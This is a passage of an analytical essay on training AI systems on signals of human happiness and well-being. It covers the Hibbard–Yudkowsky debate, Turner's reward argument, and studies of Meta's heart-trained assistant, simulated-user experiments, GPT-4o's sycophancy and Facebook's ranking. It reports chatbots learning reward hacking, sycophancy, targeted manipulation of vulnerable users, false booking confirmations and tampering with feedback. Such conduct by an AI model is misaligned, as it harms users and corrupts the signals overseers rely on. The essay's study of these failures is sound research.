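Hibbard had also changed his proposal. He now rejected the fixed recogniser of 2001 and pointed to a design from 2004 with two sets of learning processes. One learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when the humans it currently recognises agree with it, so the recogniser never becomes fixed. The other learns how to act, and its reward is happiness as judged by the first. Hibbard challenged Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version, in which the AI counts dead people as maximally unhappy,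 gives more weight to unhappiness than to happiness, and learns what makes each person happy in the long term. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* cites a 2012 work by Hibbard in connection with another approach, in which an AI values states of the world instead of a reward signal that it could hijack.

Hibbard gave his most appealing reply in the 2003 exchange. Babies, he argued, begin by valuing milk, warmth and smiles, and as they learn about the world these simple values grow into a rich attachment to their mother. He loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording. This is a reasonable account of how human love develops, but it is weak evidence about machines, because the baby has a human brain and Hibbard already cared about his wife as well as her voice.

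### Knowing the difference and caring about it

Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a smiling person, but he thought this was trivial, since two pictures are different if their pixels are different. The important question is which of them the AI counts as a good example, and that can't be determined from the pictures alone.

The same answer applies to an AI that knows exactly what people want. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* explains Yudkowsky's view with the example of an AI that has the goal of making humans happy and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. The AI understands their protests and knows that its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake, but it doesn't care, because they never programmed it to want what they want. This is no more contradictory than a con artist understanding a victim's wishes very well without sharing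 them.

This defeats the idea that intelligence alone would prevent the mistake. But Hibbard also wanted to put the recogniser inside the reward, so that the AI would care about whatever the recogniser classed as happiness. A lot then depends on how good the recogniser is when engineers connect it. In the 2001 design, they rely on what fairly simple machines have learned. The 2004 design keeps learning from human agreement, but Yudkowsky thought the same problem would arise with agreement, because the AI might count tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement. Hibbard answered that people agree almost unanimously about what a human is, and that an AI rewarded for agreeing with them would learn this too.

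Progress in AI has since helped Hibbard's side of this argument. In 2008 Yudkowsky compared teaching an AI what is good from examples to teaching a neural network chess from won and lost games, which he said had not worked. DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, using a neural network and a search through possible moves. Today's language models also have a good grasp of everyday ideas such as kindness and consolation, although they are far less capable than the superintelligent machines Hibbard and Yudkowsky were discussing. A developer could now build a much better recogniser than Hibbard could have in 2001. However, success in ordinary cases doesn't show how the recogniser would judge cases that nobody has thought of, and strong optimisation tends to lead to such cases.

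### Does the reward become the goal?

Hibbard and Yudkowsky both expected a rewarded machine to end up with a goal, though they disagreed about which one. In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner challenged a common version of this assumption, that a trained system will want its reward. Turner argued that reward strengthens the patterns of thought and behaviour that led to it, but doesn't automatically create a desire for reward.

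Suppose a household robot gets a reward whenever someone smiles, and early in training it earns smiles by telling jokes and carrying the shopping. Training makes it more likely to do both. It has never paralysed anyone's face into a smile, so training has never strengthened that behaviour. The robot may later work out that paralysing faces would bring more reward, but if by then it cares about jokes and shopping, it has no obvious reason to paralyse anyone. Højmark and colleagues note, citing Turner, that a model can consistently earn high rewards without any internal concept of reward.

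On this view, the machine would pursue a collection of things that used to produce smiles, rather than happiness or smiles themselves. Turner still thought something would probably go wrong, but was unsure what.

The disagreement is partly about which systems the argument covers. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to an online forum, contrasts Turner's view with the writer gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner had in mind methods that adjust a policy directly after each reward. A system that predicts how much reward each possible plan would bring, and picks the plan with the highest prediction, can choose a plan it has never tried. Hibbard's machines, which were supposed to act on predictions of future happiness, sound more like the second kind.

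Another response is that a language model has already read about rewards, graders and AI training when reinforcement learning begins. Training could therefore strengthen thoughts about reward, which a robot that starts from nothing would not have. Turner later accepted this point and came to think reward-seeking more likely, but still predicted that ordinary training would not produce a system that cares mainly about the reward signal itself.

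In a closely related test, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They further trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents in which the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If the documents had described only the grader's preference, the model might have inferred that everyone else shared it. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that required choosing between keeping an explicit promise and finishing the work.

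A version of the model from late in training broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9 per cent of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The model's behaviour had therefore come to depend much more on how the documents described the grader.

This is hard to explain if training strengthened only ordinary habits such as finishing code or keeping promises. It fits Turner's later view better, since the model already knew what a grader was and training could strengthen its thoughts about graders. But the finding doesn't show that the model wanted reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count any sensitivity to the grader's preferences as reward-seeking, even if the model wants approval for some further purpose, such as avoiding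 modification. Their results are also mainly about coding, but an assistant trained on evening ratings might similarly learn to consider what number the user will pick instead of how the user is doing.

### Three different failures

Smiley faces, permanent smiles and drugs often appear together in this debate, but they call for different remedies. An AI that produces smiley faces or mannequins has learned the wrong category, because its recogniser classes them as happy people. A better recogniser would solve this problem, so Hibbard's points about accuracy and human agreement are relevant.

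In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has learned exactly which expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, but when it becomes powerful, it wires people's faces into permanent smiles. The recogniser still works perfectly, but the smiles no longer have anything to do with happiness. This is tampering, in which an AI takes control of the signal that determines its reward. Whether an AI has a reason to tamper depends on how its reward is set up, which researchers have analysed with formal models of incentives.

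Drugs are harder to classify. In 2003, Yudkowsky imagined "euphoride", a drug that would satisfy a reward for happy expressions. If it changed only people's expressions, giving it to them would be tampering. But if it gave them real and lasting pleasure, the signal would be accurate, and a hedonist would have to count this as a success. Anyone who still objects must think people value something besides happiness.

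Nozick's experience machine tests this third failure without the other two, since the people in it are real and are as happy as they appear. If plugging everyone in would still be a mistake, the fault lies in making happiness the only goal. Nozick explained this partly by saying that people want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* gives a similar case, in which an AI respects every human value except novelty, and people might end up replaying a single perfect experience forever.

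Hibbard faced a version of this objection in 2006, when Robin Lee Powell suggested that his AI would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that the AI should look for expressions of long-term life satisfaction, not immediate pleasure. Powell answered that the AI could switch on the "satisfaction centers" instead. Hibbard responded that we recognise long-term satisfaction in people who are active, have love in their lives and do meaningful work, and that the AI would learn to recognise it too. In *Happiness maximizer*, Yudkowsky sketches how such arguments tend to go. The proposed goal moves from smiles to pleasure, then to happiness, "true happiness" and finally whatever the programmers mean, which does not specify what the AI should measure.

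Hibbard's reply succeeds against a simple experience machine, because an AI that observed how people live would notice that they were lying in tanks, which mood ratings would not reveal. The reply has trouble with subtler deceptions. Suppose the evening assistant secretly poses as the user's closest friend online. The user is active, feels loved and is sincerely satisfied, so an observer would need to know who the friend really was to see anything wrong.

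Hedonists can reply that people refuse the experience machine because they are attached to their present lives or doubt that it would work. Someone who learned they had always lived in one might well choose to stay. So the thought experiment doesn't settle what well-being is, but it limits what an audit can establish. If the auditors define W as feeling good, an assistant that raises the evening rating only by making its user feel better will pass a test of causal separation, even if it has taken away much of what the user cares about.

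### What applies to present systems

The premise that examples don't determine which category is learned applies fully to current AI systems. If the replies that helped people also pleased them, those examples could teach a reward model to predict either what helps people or what pleases them.

Easy substitutes for happiness are also a problem today, but on a much smaller scale. A chatbot can't build mannequins or rewire faces, but it can flatter, and people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated flattering advice more highly. The scenarios with galaxies and permanent smiles require a system that could overpower humanity. Yudkowsky's argument gives good reason to think that nobody can yet rule out a disaster from such a system, but it is less convincing as a prediction of what the system would pursue.

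Good behaviour now is evidence of good behaviour later only if a system with worse aims would have been less likely to behave well now. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that an assistant cares about its users and that it cares only about their ratings. If both kinds of assistant would pass every test, even a thousand passes leave the odds unchanged. But if the assistant that cares only about ratings has a one-in-five chance of failing each test, and the other would always pass, ten passes raise the probability that the assistant cares about its users to about 90 per cent. Yudkowsky's premise is correct for tests that both kinds would pass, which may be the only tests available for a system too weak to get its reward in any harmful way. But if AI systems become more capable gradually, some will probably try to game their rewards before they can do it well, and developers can look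 for these attempts.

A test works less well if the system knows it is being tested. In one of the examples that Højmark and colleagues selected, a model sided with users against the grader because it thought graders would reward that choice. The AI Yudkowsky describes, which behaves well until it can defeat humanity, would have to be far more capable than this model, but models can already behave well because someone may be checking.

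## Gaming seen in experiments and deployed systems

Companies have rewarded deployed systems for earning hearts, thumbs-ups and comments, and several have published the results. Their accounts rarely include a measure of well-being, so they show more clearly how much a signal rose than whether anyone was better off. A laboratory experiment with simulated users adds evidence that companies would struggle to find in their own data and that would be unethical to gather by testing the public.

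### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Users of Meta's AI assistant can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which the company calls a love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these hearts as a reward. The hearts were a proxy for satisfaction, which the researchers judged by whether people came back. They preferred hearts to thumbs-ups partly because hearts correlated more strongly with retention. A 10-percentage-point higher share of hearted replies on a user's first day was associated with 8 per cent higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5 per cent for thumbs-ups.

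Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. A model that always predicted "no heart" would be useless despite being right 99.9 per cent of the time, so the researchers assembled a million examples in which a tenth of the replies had hearts. They trained a small language model on these examples to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the one with a heart higher about 85 per cent of the time. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because people seldom react warmly to a refusal.

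Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a larger model, Llama 3 70B, on rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version, while hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The model drafted four replies at a time and learned from the best-scoring one, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

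| Weight on hearts | Change in the rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The assistant learned to say goodbye because people often send a heart as they leave a chat. Messages containing "bye" were about twice as likely to have a heart as the average message, and the reward model learned this association. In one conversation, a user said hello, and the assistant replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight said "bye" turn after turn. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one sample conversation, a user said the day was going badly. The baseline asked what was on the user's mind, while a heart-trained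 version left out that question and added reassurance and a list of resources.

Goodbyes can explain only a little of the rise in hearts, though. The share of replies with "bye" went up by about 2 percentage points in the most heavily trained version. If those extra goodbyes earned hearts at twice the average rate, they would raise the overall rate by about 2 per cent, but it rose by 28 per cent. Most of the rise probably came from tone, since the replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks.

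The predicted chance of a heart rose by 18 and 33 per cent in the two trained versions, and both figures fall within the margins of error of the live results. Users did send more hearts, so the assistant had not simply fooled the reward model. The failure was in using hearts as a measure of how useful a conversation was.

Han and colleagues regard the version with a weight of 0.1 as a healthy compromise with no visible reward hacking. That is generous, because its use of "bye" nearly tripled and it too asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. They also suggest that future training would do better to count a predicted heart only if the reply already scores well for helpfulness. The live test counted hearts but didn't measure how users fared afterwards. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a reply can easily be pleasant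 without being useful.

### Engagement with Meta's AI characters

In a more recent example, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the models behind companion-style AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement. Trained annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Other models predicted whether a user would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and the team used those predictions to help choose training examples.

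Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta tested eight new versions of its chatbot on the public, each for seven days against the version then in use. Seven raised engagement. The exception was version 12, with which engagement per active user fell by 2.9 per cent. On users' conversations, the reward model scored version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, when 50 to 65 per cent was normal. On conversations from internal testing, the figure was only 43.7 per cent.

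Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards responses that the reward model could not score reliably. They now treat a win rate above 65 per cent, or a large gap between the two sets of conversations, as a warning. They also cut back on emojis, which had become much more frequent in versions 11 and 12. But version 11 had been one of the most successful releases, with engagement per active user up by 18.2 per cent, so a live test of engagement alone would have raised no concern about emojis.

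The engineers caught this failure because they could measure engagement, their real goal, within a week. Nobody has an equally quick live test of well-being. Nie and colleagues mention well-being as one purpose of conversations with the characters, but they measure success by engagement, safety and how well a character follows its instructions. We don't know whether the seven successful versions were good for people.

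### Manipulation of simulated users

It would be unethical for a company to release a manipulative chatbot to find out whom it harms, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to simulate users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training. The simulated users talked to it and rated the conversations, and the researchers labelled the highest-rated conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated thumbs-down. They then updated the model with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from single replies labelled good or bad, and repeated the cycle several times.

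They chose four settings in which they expected trouble.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage them, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking help | Good news about a booking, when they couldn't see that it had failed | To claim success, ignore the failure or cast doubt on the trip |
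| Advice on a risky first step | The chatbot's later replies, if they had taken the step and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks, so that more users took it |
| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The original model behaved well except in some of the advice conversations, but harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The same pattern appeared in models from another family, Gemma-2, with up to 27 billion parameters.

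In these first experiments every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is least realistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore had 98 per cent of the therapy users reward sound advice and 2 per cent reward encouragement of harmful plans. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2 per cent from their background descriptions, and it encouraged their plans while giving everybody else appropriate advice. The descriptions contained hints that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the targeting did not depend on those particular hints.

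The researchers also gave one of the trained models a private scratchpad to reason in before replying. When it gave harmful advice, it almost always justified the advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and it often proposed deceiving the user for the user's own good. The model had no scratchpad during training, so training never rewarded this reasoning. Williams and colleagues compare it to motivated reasoning in people, who can build elaborate arguments for what they were already inclined to do. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced a reply, so it can't establish that the model intended to manipulate anybody. But it does show that a chatbot's professed concern for well-being is very weak evidence of actual concern.

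#### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up as much as three quarters of the data, the harm in therapy conversations fell only a little. But the trained models did better on public safety tests, so a developer might have thought the remedy had worked.

The other was to have a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, and no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users who decide to stay at home may never suspect this manipulation, though they would discover a false booking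 when they found they had no ticket.

Filtering also failed in therapy talk and political questions. The filter removed most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave badly from the borderline ones that got through.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity would have missed much of this because they don't contain the cues that set off the behaviour. The manipulative models often scored about the same as the original model, and when only 2 per cent of the therapy users were exploitable, there was no difference in scores.

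#### How far the simulation carries over

The researchers simulated the users in these experiments and wrote the instructions that made them exploitable. Most of the conversations lasted one or two turns, and Williams and colleagues call the feedback in the risky-step setting unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what training does if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many users do. Anthropic's thumbs-up data suggest that some do, since conversations with potential for distorted beliefs were rated unusually well. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues with human raters, in which training led models to mislead the raters about factual and coding answers.

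*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports later experiments with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, on public policy, finance and health. It measures separately how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether they change what people believe or do. The distinction matters because a model could try constantly and fail, or it could succeed with a few people and an average would hide this. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) addresses the narrower problem of measuring and detecting manipulation that targets users' vulnerabilities.

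People can also exploit the training loop. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) concerns users who give feedback strategically to insert knowledge into a model that then serves everybody. A developer who trains on thumbs-ups therefore has to worry about some users manipulating the model, as well as about the model's effects on its users.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 a reward based on users' thumbs-ups contributed to a public failure. On the 24th OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, the company changed the model's standing instructions on the 27th and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

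OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI said it had combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, better use of the model's memory of past chats, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

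A reward can lose influence even if its weight stays the same. In Meta's experiment, the weight on helpfulness stayed at 0.7. When the researchers added a reward for hearts with a weight of 0.3, the total weight rose from 1 to 1.3, so helpfulness's share fell from 70 per cent to about 54 per cent. The helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent.

OpenAI's checks before release had two gaps. None of the tests a new model had to pass measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI also tried the update on a small group of users, who liked it, but it measured their response by thumbs-ups, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The update's training had rewarded thumbs-ups, so it would be expected to do well in such a trial whether or not it gave good advice.

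Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results and a favourable response from users, and released the update. It has since called this the wrong decision and said that it will block releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics are good.

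This account is valuable because companies rarely explain such failures in detail, but it is an early assessment by the company responsible. It includes no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward, so we don't know how much that reward contributed. OpenAI also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. There are no figures for how many people acted on bad advice during those few days or were harmed.

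One remedy in the first statement was to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Like any delayed rating, this would not detect flattery that users still believed when they gave the rating.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's 2018 overhaul of its News Feed is the closest thing to a large trial of training AI on human well-being, because Mark Zuckerberg said its purpose was to improve people's well-being. It involved ranking posts, though, rather than training a chatbot. Research suggested that talking with friends online was good for people and that scrolling passively was not. Zuckerberg told product teams to aim for meaningful interactions instead of relevant content, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

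Facebook had to replace well-being with a series of proxies that its software could use. According to Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, the company asked a panel of thousands of users which content had been most meaningful to them, and designed its systems to predict those experiences. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, announced that the feed would favour posts from friends and family and posts likely to start a back-and-forth in the comments.

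Facebook turned this into a points system, which Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe from internal documents in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare 30. Facebook then applied multipliers based on how well the people knew each other. Before those multipliers, a photograph of a new baby with 200 likes would get 200 points, while a quarrel with 20 significant comments would get 600.

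*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook's ranking had treated every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes since 2017. An employee had warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam and clickbait. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found disproportionate misinformation and toxicity in posts that drew angry reactions, according to an extract from the same article in Machine Learning Times. The company eventually cut the value of an angry face to zero, according to Inverse.

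#### What Facebook's own staff found

Some of the results were good. According to one internal memo, content shared by close connections was more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances. Time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the number of people using Facebook each day mostly rose. Comments fell more slowly than before. This had been a second, less publicised aim of the change, because comments, likes and reshares had all declined during 2017.

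When data scientists surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said that their feeds had got worse. Publishers and political parties had noticed what the new system rewarded. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from half to 80 per cent because of the change. Parties in Spain said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that staff felt pressure to make bad content. BuzzFeed had a commercial interest, having lost 13 per cent of its traffic in half a year, but Facebook's own researchers reached similar conclusions.

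Hagey and Horwitz also describe how Zuckerberg responded when staff proposed a remedy. The ranking boosted posts that long chains of strangers were likely to reshare, and removing this boost for civic and health information had reduced false content. In 2020 Zuckerberg was open to testing the removal more widely, but not to launching it if it materially lowered the company's score for meaningful social interactions, its proxy for well-being, even though the change might have served people better.

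Facebook defended itself by saying, correctly, that political divisions in society are much older than the ranking change. A vice president of engineering added that people will find some way to exploit any optimisation. The company also went back to asking people directly. *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) explains that Facebook had begun asking users who their closest friends were, to better predict whose posts they would want to see.

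#### What outside researchers found

Outside evidence only partly supports this account. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) analysed more than 190 million posts from a sample of the pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed. It used the trend before 2018 to estimate what would have happened without the change. The political share of posts was higher than this estimate by 15.5 per cent in relative terms in the first year and by 22.1 per cent by the fourth, but the number of political posts hardly changed.

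Zaman and colleagues infer that the new ranking filtered out non-political posts, but their data cover what pages published, not what the feed displayed. The figures may fit better with pages publishing fewer non-political posts, perhaps because those posts no longer reached many people. The four years also included elections, the pandemic and later ranking changes, and the researchers call their results directional.

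Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, tracked American users' engagement with 1,231 news sites from 2017 to 2020. After Facebook's 2018 ranking change, engagement rose, the gap between what liberals and conservatives read widened moderately, and low-quality sources gained ground for a time. In 2020 Facebook appears to have changed the ranking again to limit toxic and divisive posts, partly by reducing the advantage of reshares. Engagement then fell, but the gap widened even more and low-quality news rebounded. The pandemic began at about the same time. So higher engagement doesn't reliably accompany worse news, and neither shift can be attributed to the ranking alone.

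*Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025), a study of six countries, found that negative news posts, especially political ones, drew fewer reactions and comments than other news posts, and about as many shares. The pattern varied widely between outlets, so parties may have been right that attacks worked for them, even if negativity does not increase engagement for the average news post.

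None of these studies measured well-being, and Partnership on AI points out that Facebook never published an evaluation of whether its plan had worked. Nobody outside the company can therefore say whether a change meant to improve well-being raised or lowered it. The best-known figure, a 5 per cent drop in time spent, comes from late 2017, before the January announcement. Fortune (2018) attributed the drop to the News Feed changes, but Partnership on AI traces it to a related change to video.

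### What the averages hid

Most of these companies judged success by an average over all users, which can rise even while a system harms a few of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2 per cent of the therapy chatbot's users are exploitable, and that sound advice wins approval from 30 per cent of them and 70 per cent of other users. Overall approval is 69.2 per cent. Training then teaches the chatbot to encourage the exploitable users' worst plans, and 90 per cent of them approve, which raises the overall figure to 70.4 per cent. A product team would see a small improvement, all of it due to approval from the users the chatbot was harming.

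Meta's measure for its AI characters has a similar weakness. One of its two main figures was average engagement among people who engaged at all, and the best version raised this by 19.4 per cent. Everybody may have chatted about a fifth more. But if ten people each send 10 messages a day and one of them starts sending 30, the average also rises by a fifth, from 10 to 12. Nie and colleagues' headline figures would be the same in both cases, although the first sounds harmless and the second might involve someone who is getting into difficulty.

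Averages can hide differences between kinds of content as well as between kinds of people. Facebook's feed seems to have improved for posts from close friends and worsened for politics and news. A single score for meaningful interaction could rise through either kind of content, and it gave comments the same basic value whether they were congratulations or insults.

Breaking the results down by group would help, but the developer has to know which groups to look at. Unlike age or country, a tendency to reward bad advice is hard to record, and a model trained on thousands of conversations may detect it from cues that nobody at the company has thought of. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting the conversations a model was trained on and designing tests for this kind of gaming, because general benchmarks don't contain the relevant cues.

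### Goodhart mechanisms and tampering

The cases differ in how the measure failed and in whether the failure involved tampering.

| Case | Main Goodhart mechanism | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Hearts at Meta | Causal, then extremal | Borderline |
| Meta's AI characters, version 12 | Extremal | No sign of it |
| Simulated users | Causal | Yes, in the booking setting |
| GPT-4o update | Causal | Possible, but not shown |
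| Meaningful social interactions | Adversarial and causal | Mostly not |

Hearts are a clear example of the causal mechanism. Good conversations tend to end in warm goodbyes and hearts, but adding a goodbye doesn't make a conversation good. The endless goodbyes to a user typing gibberish look more like the extremal mechanism, since few ordinary conversations resemble that one. Whether the assistant was tampering depends on whether one reads a phrase such as "sending love" as a friendly remark or as a hint about which button to press.

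Among the settings with simulated users, the false booking confirmation is the clearest case of tampering. The user's rating was sincere, but the chatbot had controlled the information behind it. In the therapy-talk setting, by contrast, users knew what they were getting and liked it. The risky first step is the strangest of the four settings, because ratings rose when users really did feel better, if only briefly. A hedonist who looked only at that conversation would find no gaming, and would have to follow the user for longer to see what was wrong.

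Flattery from GPT-4o could have changed people's standards, for instance by persuading them that a good adviser always agrees. OpenAI's account gives no evidence either way, and a few days may have been too short for such a change.

The Facebook case is adversarial because other people did most of the gaming. Mosseri had promised in advance to demote "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting, which is the closest thing in this case to tampering with the report. But the rule did nothing about posts that drew long arguments, in which the commenters were sincere and the system counted their comments correctly.

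## Causal separation: what it means and how to train for it

Meta's assistant got some of its heart reactions by saying goodbye, which did nothing for the people it was talking to. A system has causal separation if it has no such shortcuts, so that its actions affect the signal only by changing people's well-being. This definition can mean either of two things.

On a strict reading, causal separation means that the system can affect the signal only by changing the person's well-being. If you could hold well-being fixed and change what the system does, the signal would stay the same apart from noise. In the equation S = W + M + noise, M would not depend on the system. On a weaker reading, the system can affect the signal in other ways, but the training objective does not reward it for doing so. The evening assistant could still send a compliment at five to nine, and the user might still pick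 a higher number, but the assistant's reward would not increase as a result.

Developers can sometimes achieve strict separation for equipment. An assistant without access to the slider's settings can't move the slider's starting position. But nobody can stop a talking assistant from influencing its user's moods and opinions without also removing most of its chances to help, so research on training mostly aims at the weaker kind of separation.

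### Causal influence diagrams

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines precisely when a system has a reason to influence something. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which a square stands for the system's decision, a diamond for its reward and a circle for anything else that matters. Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop.

In a diagram of the evening rating, the square represents what the assistant does during the day. Arrows lead from it to four circles: the user's well-being, the user's mood at nine o'clock, the user's standards for a good day, and the slider's settings. Each of these has an arrow to a fifth circle, the rating, which has an arrow to the diamond.

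A system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable X if influencing X is a means of getting reward. For the exact definition, let U be the reward, and let U(X_d) be the reward if X took the value it would have had under decision d, while everything else the system does stayed as it is. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

expected U(X_d) ≠ expected U.

A diagram allows such an incentive over X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through X, to the reward.

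All the circles in the evening diagram lie on such a path. The assistant may therefore have an incentive to improve the user's well-being, as the developer hopes, but also to influence the user's mood at nine, the user's standards and the slider. It has no incentive to influence the weather, which it can't change, or the sleep of a neighbour who hears it through the wall, which doesn't affect the rating. It could still keep the neighbour awake, because the test covers only what the assistant might influence to increase its reward, not side effects.

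The incentive is impossible if the diagram has no path for it, but a path shows only that the incentive is possible, not how strong it is. The result also depends on the arrows being right, which is hard to ensure when the reward comes from a model trained on people's ratings. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) warn in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that users' characteristics can confound such models. For instance, if cheerful people ask for more recipes and also rate more generously, a reward model may learn to score talk of recipes highly, although it makes nobody happier. They recommend targeted interventions because the limits of data from ordinary use are hard to overcome in any other way.

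Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the recommender may have an incentive to change the opinions. They suggest rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from what the user originally liked. Changing the user's opinions then no longer affects the reward. But the model has to predict what the user would have clicked before earlier posts changed their opinions, so its training data might come from posts offered one at a time.

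### Four routes for tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between changing the function that computes a reward, including the human feedback that trains it, and giving that function misleading information. For signals of well-being, it is more useful to ask what the system acts on. It can act on the instrument, the report, the person's standards of judgement, or the choice of who gets asked and when.

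For instance, the evening assistant might keep the user talking past nine on bad evenings so that the question expires. This is easy to overlook because every recorded answer is honest. Suppose the user would rate five evenings of a week at 8 and two at 3, an average of about 6.6. If the assistant prevents ratings on the two bad evenings, the average rises to 8. An assistant with many users could also raise its average by annoying the unhappy ones until they leave.

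Engineers can protect the instrument with access controls. They can also choose people at random and count the missing answers, which makes it harder for the assistant to influence who gets asked. Reports and standards are harder to protect because they depend on the user's mind, which the assistant has to influence to be useful.

### Path-specific objectives

One proposal is to let the assistant influence the user's mind but give it no credit for doing so. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Their main example is a person's preferences. They train the system only on the effects its actions have on the reward through causal paths that avoid the delicate part.

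To calculate this, they use a nested counterfactual, a "what if" inside another "what if". Let a be the action under consideration, ā a default action such as doing nothing, and Z the delicate part. The score for a is

U(a, Z(ā)),

the reward that would follow from action a if Z had developed as it would have under ā.

Suppose the evening rating is the user's well-being plus a bonus for low expectations, and the user's standards are the delicate part. The path-specific score is the well-being an action produces plus the default action's bonus, which is zero.

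| Action | Well-being | Bonus from low expectations | Rating | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (default) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Get the boiler repaired | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Lower the user's expectations | 5 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Do both | 7 | 3 | 10 | 7 |

An assistant trained on the rating both repairs the boiler and lowers expectations. The path-specific score doesn't reward lowering expectations, but it doesn't penalize it either, so the assistant has no reason to avoid it and might do it by accident or out of habit.

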